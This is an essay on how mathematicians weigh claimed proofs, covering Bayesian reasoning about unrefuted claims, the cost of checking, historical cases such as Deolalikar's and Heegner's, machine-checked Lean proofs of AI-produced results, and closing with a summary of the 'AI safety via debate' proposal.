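In 2026 more than 150 experts signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics. One of them, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg, warned in a statement quoted by Futurism that automated techniques can produce plausible but incorrect arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. Physics referees may already have accepted such an argument. *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports that *Physics Letters B* published an article based on GPT-5's work and that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, after studying it for a while, concluded that it was nonsense.

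The signs can also count against correct proofs. In a November 2025 discussion among Lean users, Tao (2025) observed that mathematicians leave traces of their search in the finished text, for instance in the order they introduce the parts of an argument, and contrasted this with machine-generated proofs. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view that AI-assisted proofs almost entirely lack the expected story of how someone arrived at them. A correct proof of this kind may well look like a paper that jumps into technicalities without an idea.

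Signs that concern the mathematics remain more reliable. A method that would show that 2-SAT is hard fails no matter who or what wrote it up. But an author can now ask a model to add a section explaining why the proof doesn't apply to 2-SAT, so a reader should give that section little credit until he has checked it.

Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who lose their old signs of quality may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports that when nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, their evaluations of identical arguments changed depending on whether the supposed author was a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. This can be reasonable, since a reader may fill in a small gap for a colleague who surely knows how to fill it. But a reader who has already judged the text more kindly because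 of the author's name shouldn't count the name again when estimating the odds that the proof is correct.

### The value of silence

Let d stand for the detection probability, the chance that readers would have found any error by now. If the proof is wrong, it survives with probability 1 − d. If it is correct and nobody ever wrongly refutes a correct proof, it is certain to survive. The likelihood ratio for surviving is therefore:

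1 ÷ (1 − d)

Starting from a 1 percent chance of being correct, the results are:

| Detection probability d | Survival multiplies the odds by | Chance that the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91% |

Surviving scrutiny raises the probability that a claim is correct mostly when d is close to 1. One of Aaronson's commenters advised waiting a week or two with any well-publicised claim, because if it has lasted that long, "it's more likely to be wrong in a more interesting way." The joke assumes that a claim that has lasted is still probably wrong, and the table supports this for any claim that starts with a probability near 1 percent and survives scrutiny weaker than d = 0.99.

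For an error to become public, a competent person has to read the relevant part, notice the error and say so publicly. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50, 80 and 90 percent, each assuming the previous steps have happened. Then d, the chance that an error becomes public, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the lack of a refutation raises a 1 percent probability that the proof is correct to only about 1.6 percent. Readers who tell only the author, or who stay silent to avoid a quarrel, lower d, as do people who never open the file.

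The scrutiny also applies only to the version that people read. In 2010 Aaronson told MIT News that whenever someone pointed out a problem, Deolalikar tended to answer that he would address it in the next draft. Scrutiny of the old draft still counts for the steps that the new draft keeps, but the repaired steps start again at d = 0.

The assumption that nobody wrongly refutes a correct proof is a simplification. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) mentions a correct proof that mathematicians thought was flawed because of a relatively superficial confusion. If f is the chance that scrutiny faults a correct proof, the ratio for surviving scrutiny becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d). With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, that is 9.5 instead of 10, so the simplification makes little difference when nobody has reported an error.

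A reported error matters more than the lack of one. The ratio for a reported error is f/d, which is zero only if f is zero. With the same figures it is about 1/18, so a proof with a 50 percent chance of being correct would fall to about 5 percent. Other people can then check the reported error, and the same reasoning applies to it. Three days after Neil Immerman's objection to Deolalikar's manuscript became public, Lipton and Regan noted that nobody, to their knowledge, had disputed it, though there had been ample time. Many capable people were following the case and Deolalikar had strong reason to answer, so the lack of any dispute was good evidence that Immerman was right.

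### The preprint of 2008

Shmuel Friedland of the University of Illinois at Chicago wrote the graph isomorphism preprint that prompted the ten signs. Aaronson first reported that Friedland had found the bug, but added a correction on 5 January 2008 after László Babai, a leading expert on the problem, wrote to say that this wasn't quite what had happened. In the 9 January revision of *On the graph isomorphism problem*, Friedland (2008) credits Babai and three others with pointing out the error.

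Friedland had turned the problem into geometry. Two networks are the same, apart from their labels, exactly when certain linear equations have a solution inside a particular polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A computer can find such a solution quickly if the polytope has a short description, and Friedland claimed to have one. An example by one of his correspondents, J. Rosenberg, showed that Friedland's description gave too big a polytope for networks of four or more points. A solution in the extra part doesn't show that the networks are the same. For networks of two points the polytopes coincide, so a reader who tried only this smallest case would have found that the claim held. Noga Alon and Babai also noticed that the approach applied equally to an NP-complete problem, so if it had worked, it would have proved that P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

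The three commenters who had liked the preprint and the four correspondents had the same text, but their chances of finding the error evidently differed enormously. Approval from readers whose chance d of finding an error is near zero is almost no evidence that a proof is correct, however many of them there are. It also wasn't certain that experts would study the preprint. Another commenter quoted Babai as saying that "the extraordinary interest compelled me to set everything else aside" and study the paper. Had the preprint attracted less interest, the same error might have gone unnoticed for months, and the lack of a refutation would have been very weak evidence that the proof was correct.

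### The week of Deolalikar's manuscript

Public scrutiny of Deolalikar's claim began around 8 August 2010, when Lipton asked in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal to NP* (Lipton, 2010) whether the paper was correct and sent readers to look at it. Four days later he published Immerman's letter in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (Lipton, 2010).

The letter explains why the manuscript describes a class smaller than P. Deolalikar treated a fast computation as a logical rule applied in rounds, each of which adds new facts until nothing changes. He assumed that no round depends on the order of the elements. Immerman gave a standard counterexample. Its rule starts with the facts about which element comes directly after which, and each round adds that a comes before c whenever a comes before b and b comes before c. The distance these facts cover doubles each round, reaching 1,024 places after ten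 rounds, and every round uses the order. Deolalikar also assumed that the rounds need only record facts about single elements, never about pairs or larger groups. With these restrictions, the rules can't express every problem in P.

Urquhart reported on 13 August that Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell had made very similar objections before Immerman. Their four objections allow a rough estimate of d. If people look for an error independently and an average of four find it, the chance that none does is at most e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent, so d is about 0.98. But the four may not have been independent, since they were following the same discussion. If they count as only two, the bound is e⁻², or about 14 percent, and d is about 0.86.

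A claim that started with a 1 percent chance of being correct and survived a week like that would therefore rise to between 7 and 35 percent. It would still probably be wrong, but it would clearly deserve the attention of more specialists. Few claims get that much scrutiny. Aaronson called the effort heroic and doubted that people could repeat it several times a year.

### Errors that take longer

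An estimate from Deolalikar's case is likely to be too high for errors in general, because people found that error quickly. By contrast, a subtle error in the central claim of Babai's own work on graph isomorphism took a year of close scrutiny to find, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory Problem Strikes Back* (2017). In November 2015 Babai had announced a method for the problem whose running time was "quasi-polynomial", which means that it grows only a little faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Harald Helfgott of the University of Göttingen found the error, and Babai retracted the claim on 4 January 2017. He announced a repair five days later, and Helfgott then confirmed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished — Again* (2017).

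The two cases probably differ because of the kind of error in each. Deolalikar's approach was wrong as a whole, so readers could find problems with it in several ways, including through the comparison with easy problems. Babai's error was local and he could fix it within days, so almost everything around it was correct and gave readers little reason for suspicion. This suggests that d should usually be higher for fatal errors than for repairable gaps. A proof that has survived a year of expert reading may therefore still need a correction, but the chance that it has a fatal error has fallen much more than the chance that it has a repairable gap.

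Some errors, such as Voevodsky's, took far longer than a year to locate, and lists of known errors omit any that everyone has missed.

### Experiments on judging proofs

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by giving many mathematicians the same argument. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

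The last result makes sense because a reader who thinks he has found a bad step can point to it, while one who has found nothing may have missed something. But the study doesn't give d directly, because mathematicians who judged the proof valid may have noticed a small gap and knowingly accepted it. As the study's title suggests, the mathematicians may have seen the same step and disagreed about whether a proof at that level had to justify it.

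Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. They showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who were divided only on a visual one and a computer-assisted one and regarded both as atypical. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. This suggests that f, the chance of faulting a correct proof, is low for short and conventional arguments. We can infer little from it about d, which depends on how readers treat incorrect arguments.

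Mathematicians disagree more about other qualities of a proof than about whether it is valid. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate one proof and found widespread disagreement about its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Several of the ten signs, such as weak techniques or the lack of a new idea, leave at least as much room for disagreement.

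Even a good result on a short proof wouldn't carry over to a long manuscript. Suppose a mathematician has a 70 percent chance of catching an error in any passage he reads closely, and he reads a fifth of a hundred-page paper closely. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, his d is 0.14. Five such readers who choose their pages independently have a combined d of about 0.53, which only about doubles the odds that the proof is correct. If all five read the same twenty pages, where the main idea is, nobody has read the other eighty closely.

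## Weighing the cost of checking against the cost of dismissing a true result

Somebody could read the other eighty pages closely. That would tell more than several quick looks, but the hours have to come out of a mathematician's own research. A simple rule can help him decide whether to spend them. He should check the proof if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the proof is correct, and r is the chance that nobody else would rescue it if he dismissed it. L is the loss if a correct proof stays dismissed, and C is the time a check takes, both in hours of expert work. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, which is zero if the proof is wrong or someone else would have rescued it.

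Suppose p is 0.5 percent, which is close to the base rate for claims about P versus NP, r is 10 percent, and a full check takes 60 hours. Then p × r is 0.0005, and the check is worth making only if L exceeds 60/0.0005 = 120,000 hours, or about 67 years of one person's work at 1,800 hours a year. If 40 specialists each spend 300 hours a year on the problem, their total is 12,000 hours a year, so dismissing a correct proof would have to set them back by more than ten years to justify the check.

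| Case | p | r | C (hours) | L must exceed (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5% | 10% | 60 | 120,000 |
| A less promising manuscript | 0.05% | 10% | 60 | 1,200,000 |
| A source that is right half the time | 50% | 10% | 60 | 1,200 |
| Many experts are already reading it | 0.5% | 1% | 60 | 1,200,000 |
| Nobody else will ever read it | 0.5% | 100% | 60 | 12,000 |
| One hour is enough to check it | 0.5% | 10% | 1 | 2,000 |
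| It takes months to check | 0.5% | 10% | 600 | 1,200,000 |

Because the rule multiplies p, r and L, a tenfold change in any of them matters as much as a tenfold change in C. From the starting case, r can rise only tenfold, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but p can rise a hundredfold when the manuscript comes from a better source, and C can be anything from ten minutes to several years. L is the hardest to estimate. When experts already believe a result, as most do with P ≠ NP, dismissing a correct proof wouldn't leave them with a false belief, so L is mainly the value of the ideas in the proof. Aaronson told a commenter in 2010 that proving P ≠ NP was the field's central goal mostly because of how much people would have to learn about computation on the way.

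The rule leaves out the value of a refutation to other readers. If five hundred people are each about to spend an evening on a manuscript, whoever publicly points out a fatal error on the first day saves them that time. This is a good reason to check a famous claim even when it is almost certainly wrong.

### Checking in stages

A reader can decide in stages whether to commit the 60 hours. He can read for ten minutes, decide whether to spend an hour, and then decide whether to spend a week.

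Suppose 1,000 manuscripts arrive and 5 of them are correct. Ten minutes of reading eliminates 90 percent of the wrong ones, and a further hour eliminates 80 percent of the wrong ones that remain. Each of these two stages also loses 5 percent of the correct ones. (These rates are invented.)

| Stage | Manuscripts read | Hours spent | Share correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1,000 | 167 | 4.6% |
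| One hour | 104 | 104 | 18% |
| A 60-hour week | 24 | 1,465 | Full check |

The three stages take about 1,740 hours and find 4.5 correct proofs on average, at 385 hours each. Checking all 1,000 manuscripts in full would find all five correct proofs but take 60,000 hours, or 12,000 hours each. Staged checking therefore dismisses about half a correct proof on average, and avoiding that loss by checking everything in full would take another 58,000 hours.

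The reader applies the rule again at each stage with a new p. By the time he has to decide whether to spend the week, p has risen from 0.5 percent to 18 percent, so L need only exceed about 3,200 hours instead of 120,000. After an hour and ten minutes of checking, he can justify a week that he could not have justified at the start.

The total depends heavily on how many wrong manuscripts the first stage eliminates. If language models make them look so competent that a ten-minute check eliminates only 20 percent, the total rises to about 10,800 hours, or 2,400 for each correct proof.

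The first stage works best when many claims share the same mistake. A commenter on Aaronson's ten signs found papers claiming P ≠ NP easy to review. Behind the odd notation, the author typically argues that a computer would have to rule out every possible solution, which would also make 2-SAT hard. One author replied to such a review that his lemma was true for 3-SAT but false for 2-SAT, because 2-SAT has a fast algorithm.

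### What checking has cost in practice

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74 percent. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that he and Sam Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof in August 1998. The Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof around 1990, Hales had published counterexamples to Hsiang's work, and the dispute had made the research area "toxic" for several years. Hales hoped that his own papers would appear quickly, but twelve referees worked on them for years until they were exhausted and quit, and full publication came nearly eight years after submission. According to The Indian Express, the referees could not certify the proof as a whole.

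If each referee spent 300 hours (a guess), the total was 3,600 hours, or two working years. Starting was still reasonable. Hales was an established specialist, so p was high, and if twelve people working together could not finish, r was probably close to 1. With p at 50 percent and r at 100 percent, checking was worthwhile if L exceeded only 7,200 hours. But that threshold is correct only if the check was certain to end in a verdict. If the referees had only an even chance of reaching one, L had to exceed 14,400 hours.

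A wrong or incomplete proof can also contain useful ideas, which a reader who asks only whether it is correct may miss. In 2007 Christian Marchal appeared to claim a new proof of the Kepler conjecture, then backed away when his calculations turned out to be incomplete. But his way of dividing up space was so much better than Hales's that Hales rebuilt his own proof around it.

Most claims are unlike Marchal's. William Gasarch, a complexity theorist, explained in *Debunking Proofs* why he no longer visits websites that carry claimed solutions to P versus NP. He doesn't believe that anyone can prove P ≠ NP at present, and he thinks debunking is not worth the time of most people in the field. He adds that anyone who has debunked a few proofs and argued with their authors will agree. In terms of the rule, he thinks p is tiny and C is higher than it looks, because an author who answers every objection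 with a new draft can turn a one-hour check into months of correspondence. Gasarch also suspects that claims of P = NP may be harder to debunk, since some are just computer code.

His reasons don't include r or L. This omission matters little for one person with a full inbox and a very low p, but more if everyone in the field reasons as he does.

### Heegner's proof

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer in Berlin with no university post, published a proof about factorisation. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a whole number, for example, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A system's class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and equals 1 when it holds. Mathematicians knew nine systems with class number 1 built from the square root of a negative number, the last using √−163. Hans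 Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had shown in 1934 that there could be at most one more, and Heegner proved that there was none.

Most specialists did not accept Heegner's proof because they thought it relied on a statement from Heinrich Weber's algebra textbook that Weber had not properly proved. Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker published a different proof in 1966, and Harold Stark published another in 1967. Stark and Max Deuring then reexamined Heegner's paper and found that it was essentially correct and that any gap was small and easy to fill.

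Heegner's critics had found an error, or thought they had, but they treated a repairable gap as a fatal one. Suppose a specialist in 1952 gave the proof a 10 percent chance of being right, expected nobody else to repair it, and needed 200 hours to work through Weber. Checking was then worthwhile if L, the loss from dismissing a true result, exceeded 2,000 hours, a little over one person's working year. These figures are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would have made the check a waste.

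The theorem was only delayed, by about fourteen years, because Baker and Stark proved it without Heegner's help. His method might have stayed lost for longer. Bryan Birch saw that the paper contained a way of finding points with rational coordinates on elliptic curves, which have cubic equations. These "Heegner points" became a main tool for studying another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Baker's proof works in a completely different way, so it could not have supplied that idea. Heegner died in 1965 without the recognition he deserved.

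We know about this false dismissal because somebody reversed it. If nobody had gone back to the paper, it would now look like another failed attempt by an outsider, so we can't use known cases to estimate how often correct proofs stay dismissed.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

A reader's estimate of r depends on what other readers will do, and they may be making the same calculation. Suppose ten specialists know about a manuscript with p = 0.5 percent, C = 60 hours and L = 120,000 hours. Checking is worthwhile for each of them only if there is more than a 10 percent chance that none of the other nine will do it, so nobody checks the manuscript if they all assume that one of the others will.

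They may also decide independently, each checking with the same probability a. The situation is stable only when r is exactly 10 percent, because above that more of them would want to check, and below it fewer would:

(1 − a)⁹ = 0.1, so a ≈ 23%

The chance that nobody checks is then (1 − a)¹⁰, or about 7.7 percent. It is 1 percent with only two specialists and 9.8 percent with a hundred, so adding potential checkers makes it more likely that nobody checks the manuscript. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

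The calculation also assumes that each specialist cares about the whole loss to mathematics. If nobody else will check the proof, a check is worth p × L = 600 hours to the field, ten times the 60 hours the specialist spends on it. But if he bears only a thousandth of the loss, the check is worth 36 minutes to him, and he will sensibly do something else. A correct proof can therefore go unread even though every specialist is acting rationally.

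Journals deal with this by asking a particular person to check the paper. A referee who accepts knows that nobody else is likely to do it, so his r is close to 1. Deolalikar's manuscript, by contrast, attracted so much attention that Aaronson saw little point in cancelling his travels to duplicate what other experts were already doing. He was right that his own r was low, but only because those experts had not reasoned the same way.

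OpenAI's October release came without a named referee for each manuscript or enough volunteers to check them all. *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that researchers estimate validating the results could take years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, told The Indian Express that one does not hand a community a flood of unverified proofs and expect it to do the "unpaid labour" of checking them. A company that publishes hundreds of manuscripts does almost none of the checking and receives much of the credit if they are correct, so it has little reason to hold back the doubtful ones.

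### Audits, wording and reopening

One remedy is to check a random sample of rejected manuscripts in full. Suppose a group of mathematicians rejects 1,000 manuscripts a year after ten minutes each, then picks 20 of them at random and spends 60 hours on each. The audit takes 1,200 hours. If 0.5 percent of the rejected manuscripts are correct, it has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one, so it is a poor way to rescue proofs. It is more useful for detecting that the ten-minute test has stopped working. If AI systems had raised the share of correct manuscripts to 6.9 percent, as in the earlier example of strangers who use a good model, the audit would have about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one.

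An easier remedy is to say exactly what kind of rejection one is making. Someone who calls a manuscript "wrong" after reading only the abstract may lead others to believe that he has checked it. If ten experts do this, an eleventh may conclude that ten people have found an error, and the manuscript loses its last likely reader. If they say instead that they haven't read it, the eleventh knows that r is still high. Aaronson (2017), *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, makes a similar distinction about experts who react to a new P versus NP claim with "oh boy, not another one". He explains that this reaction means only that they know the history, not that they know the error or even that there is one.

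The same post describes a joke website that shows what happens without this care. Aaronson had registered haspvsnpbeensolved.com for a site that would accept a link to any claimed solution, display a progress bar for about 30 seconds, and then give a verdict from a secret algorithm. If the algorithm always answered no, it would have been right about every claim on Woeginger's list. But it would also answer no to a correct paper, so its answers would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader who mistook the progress bar for a check would wrongly treat them as evidence.

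Someone who rejects a proof can also state what would make them reconsider it, and nobody has to keep reading the proof in the meantime. A good condition is easy for the rejecter to verify and hard to meet with a wrong proof. For a claim that P ≠ NP, the condition could be that a named expert has read the whole proof and endorses it, or that the author can show the exact line at which the argument fails for 2-SAT. A new draft alone should not be enough, because an author can write drafts faster than anyone can read them. Independent confirmation of the theorem should also count. After Baker and Stark proved Heegner's conclusion, doubt about the conclusion was no longer a reason to doubt his proof, so his proof was more likely to be right.

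### Aaronson's offer of 2010 and his non-bet of 2017

Aaronson also made his rejection of Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP precise by pledging $200,000 if it won the Clay prize. Deolalikar would owe nothing if it didn't. Aaronson soon set the offer to expire on 1 January 2019 and explained that it concerned only this claim, not whether Deolalikar could prove P ≠ NP later. The date passed without a prize, so Aaronson paid nothing.

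Aaronson's bet was not strictly a bet, since he could not win anything. A commenter pointed out that such an offer made sense only if he was very sure. Aaronson replied that he wanted to stop having to answer emails about the proof. The offer partly achieved this, as several complexity theorists thanked him privately, and one said he could now answer such emails by mentioning the blog post.

Another commenter noticed a weakness in the terms, which depended on the prize instead of the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance, and a wait of at least two years, so a correct proof could have missed the 2019 deadline. A third commenter suggested a prediction market, in which Aaronson could have sold contracts at a price that implied a 1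 percent chance and anyone who disagreed could have bought them. This would have produced a probability without singling out one critic.

Many people called the offer nasty or elitist, and a colleague warned that it drew attention to snap judgements and away from the technical evaluation. On 12 August Aaronson conceded that the offer seemed to have been counterproductive. People who distrusted his motives learned nothing from it.

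In August 2017 Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn, who had earlier proved an important result about circuits, claimed to have proved P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote that he would again bet $200,000 against the proof, except that his last bet had not stopped people from asking him. Instead he staked only his reputation, saying that if nobody had refuted the proof by the end of the week, people could come back and tell him he was a closed-minded fool. The press mistook his remark about the money for a second bet. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*, for example, reported that he was willing to bet the $200,000.

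Blum's argument concerned circuits, which compute an answer by combining simple logical operations. In the 1980s mathematicians had proved that certain problems need enormous circuits if the only operations are AND and OR. Blum tried to extend these proofs to circuits that also use NOT, which would imply P ≠ NP. But Éva Tardos had constructed a function that needs enormous circuits without NOT and only modest ones with it, and the known methods for circuits without NOT also work on her function. If Blum's proof were valid, it would also show that her function needs enormous circuits even with NOT, which is false. The proof therefore had to contain an error, even though this reasoning did not locate it.

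Aaronson reports that by about Friday of that week, experts agreed that the proof was irreparably flawed. An anonymous commenter, "vloodin", traced the error to one of Blum's main theorems, and several experts confirmed it. Blum accepted the verdict, according to The Register's *P≠NP proof fails, Bonn boffin admits* (2017).

A dated prediction risks less money than a $200,000 pledge and is easier to judge, because "refuted by the end of the week" doesn't depend on a prize committee. Aaronson's reason for confidence is more informative than his record, since rejecting every claimed P ≠ NP proof would have worked just as well in both cases. He thought a small change to the methods of the 1980s could not yield P ≠ NP, and said this was safe to bet on at 10,000 to 1.

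Such odds can go out of date. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that someone at a dinner in November 2026 asked him whether an AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, and woke up the next morning to the announcement of a proof. After the results on Valiant's conjecture a few days later, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz.

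### Moving the cost to the claimant

Formal verification shifts the work of checking a proof from the reader to the claimant. The claimant writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks it, so the reader no longer has to follow the argument.

Hales turned to this method out of frustration with the refereeing. It makes a proof much easier for readers to check, but writing the proof takes far more work. His team completed a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. At 1,800 hours a year, that is 36,000 hours, ten times the guess above for all twelve referees. Anyone can now check the main part on a laptop in about five hours, although one set of inequalities needs about 5,000 hours of processor time.

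Formalising mathematics became much easier in 2026. In February, slides from the Topos Institute (2026) still described formalisation by human collaboration as prohibitively costly. In June, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported that AI was finishing almost every formalisation task in one of his projects within hours. A few weeks earlier, the same tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks. In September Anthropic said that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in October Hales wrote that automatic formalisation had become "a practical reality in 2026", as The Indian Express reports.

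The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November left readers little to do. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By contrast, twelve referees could not certify Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture after several years of work.

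As with Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, the reader still has to check whether the formal statement says what the author claims. Suppose someone announces a Lean proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but his file defines a prime as any whole number above zero. The theorem is then trivial, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof. Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told a symposium that checking statements and definitions against the paper is "still going to be a human activity" (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026).

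Real cases are less blatant. In May 2025 an outsider announced a Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis in González (2025), *MENTA v6*. He or she said the system had verified it with no gaps. Within minutes, a reader pointed to a line labelled, in Spanish, as a stub of the zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about. A stub is a placeholder for code that the programmer hasn't written yet.

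The authors of a formal proof can make the statement easy to check. For the Kepler conjecture, Hales's team avoided any formal definition of density. Their statement says that if balls of radius 1 don't overlap, the number of their centres within distance r of a fixed point is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

for some constant c and every r from 1 upwards. Divided by r³, the second term becomes c/r, which shrinks to zero as r grows, so the limit is the 74 percent of the cannonball pyramid. A mathematician can confirm in a few minutes that this is the Kepler conjecture.

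Alpöge's proof had another advantage in that he had not written the statement himself. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) lists the checks volunteers made within two days. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's, unaltered. A search found no added axioms and no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. Four kernels written independently of Lean's own also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one kernel. People also read through the definitions.

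These precautions are necessary when a claimant may be trying to cheat. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users, Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, the community immediately thought of several ways to fool it.

### "Formalise it or I will not read it"

In 2008 some people already thought that computer-checkable proofs would make Aaronson's ten-minute decision unnecessary. Aaronson replied that there would be fewer serious accidents if everyone buckled up, but the bloodied patient was already in the emergency room. Demanding a computer-checkable proof at that time would have amounted to refusing to read the paper, since hardly any author could spend 20 work-years producing one to get a reader's attention.

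By late 2026, it had become reasonable to demand a machine-checked proof for many claims. A public project that set AI agents to work on P versus NP in November counts a result only once Lean accepts it. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) reports that the agents produced 457 checked lemmas from 5,369 sessions in about twenty hours, faster than any human referee could have checked them.

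Asking for a formalised proof is also fairer to strangers than most ways of choosing what to read. In July 2021 a user asked the Lean community to verify Kumar Eswaran's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Indian expert committee had judged correct after a year-long open review. In the thread (Fabricius 2021, *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*), one mathematician replied that the error had been known for years, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London added that it wasn't the Lean community's job to attempt the verification. Outsiders can't easily win such a dispute by argument, but if they can formalise a correct proof, they no longer need anyone's good opinion.

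As formalising gets easier, the lack of a formal proof becomes evidence against a claim, because nobody can formalise a wrong proof of a correctly stated theorem without repairing it or exploiting a bug. If authors in some group formalise a share s of their correct proofs, a missing formal version multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 1 − s. For a company that formalises half of its correct proofs, a missing version halves the odds. If the company formalised 95 percent, the odds would fall to a twentieth of their previous value. For an author who has never used Lean and can't afford a strong model, s is close to zero, so a missing version is almost no evidence against the proof.

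The demand would exclude such authors first. Sundararajan said that companies spend millions of dollars' worth of computing to produce these proofs, and questioned whether ordinary academics would have access to comparable systems. The demand would also exclude whole fields. Buzzard told the Stanford symposium that "an awful lot of mathematics" is missing from the formal libraries. Somebody working in a missing field would have to formalise its definitions first, and a reader would then have to check them all, so C, the cost of checking, would not fall by much. Formal proofs also need upkeep, since definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean could break in the next, according to a Computational Complexity (2026) review of a book on Lean's history.

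The demand would also have ruled out Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he wrote without AI and which became public on the same day as Alpöge's. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft after the Lean proof had passed. James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If Masullo's proof is correct, it may offer an explanation that people can follow, so L is still large even though the hypothesis is now proved.

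A reader who wants the benefit of the demand without excluding these authors can ask them to formalise only the statement and the one lemma that contains the new idea, leaving the routine parts in prose. Suppose this takes an author a week and cuts the reader's check from 60 hours to 10. In the starting case, L then has to exceed 20,000 hours instead of 120,000. If the lemma is false, the author will probably discover it during that week, before anyone else works on the proof.

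## The AI debate judge and arguments nobody can check

A formal proof spares the reader from following the argument, but many questions people want AI systems to answer, such as whether a plan is safe, can't be written in Lean. A person has to judge the answer, and the argument for it may be far too long to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a human judge.

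### The debate game of 2018

In the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards the winner. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this claim has to be tested in each setting.

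"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or prices, but if both debaters are strong and always make their best point, this short exchange is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

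Another example in the paper is about counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It also has to state how many are below 500,000. At least one of its two half-counts must be false, because the correct ones add up to 78,498. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after 20 halvings a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

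The opponent wins because it can identify a false half at every split. If only one half is false each time and the opponent picks at random, its chance of reaching the false claim is about one in a million.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with time for only short computations can settle problems in P unaided, and problems in NP if someone supplies an answer to check. If the debate is played perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

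Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute until the judge has only one inference to check. The objector can't keep shifting its objection from one statement to another, because by naming the first mistake it has accepted everything before it. The objector therefore can't win this debate without locating an error.

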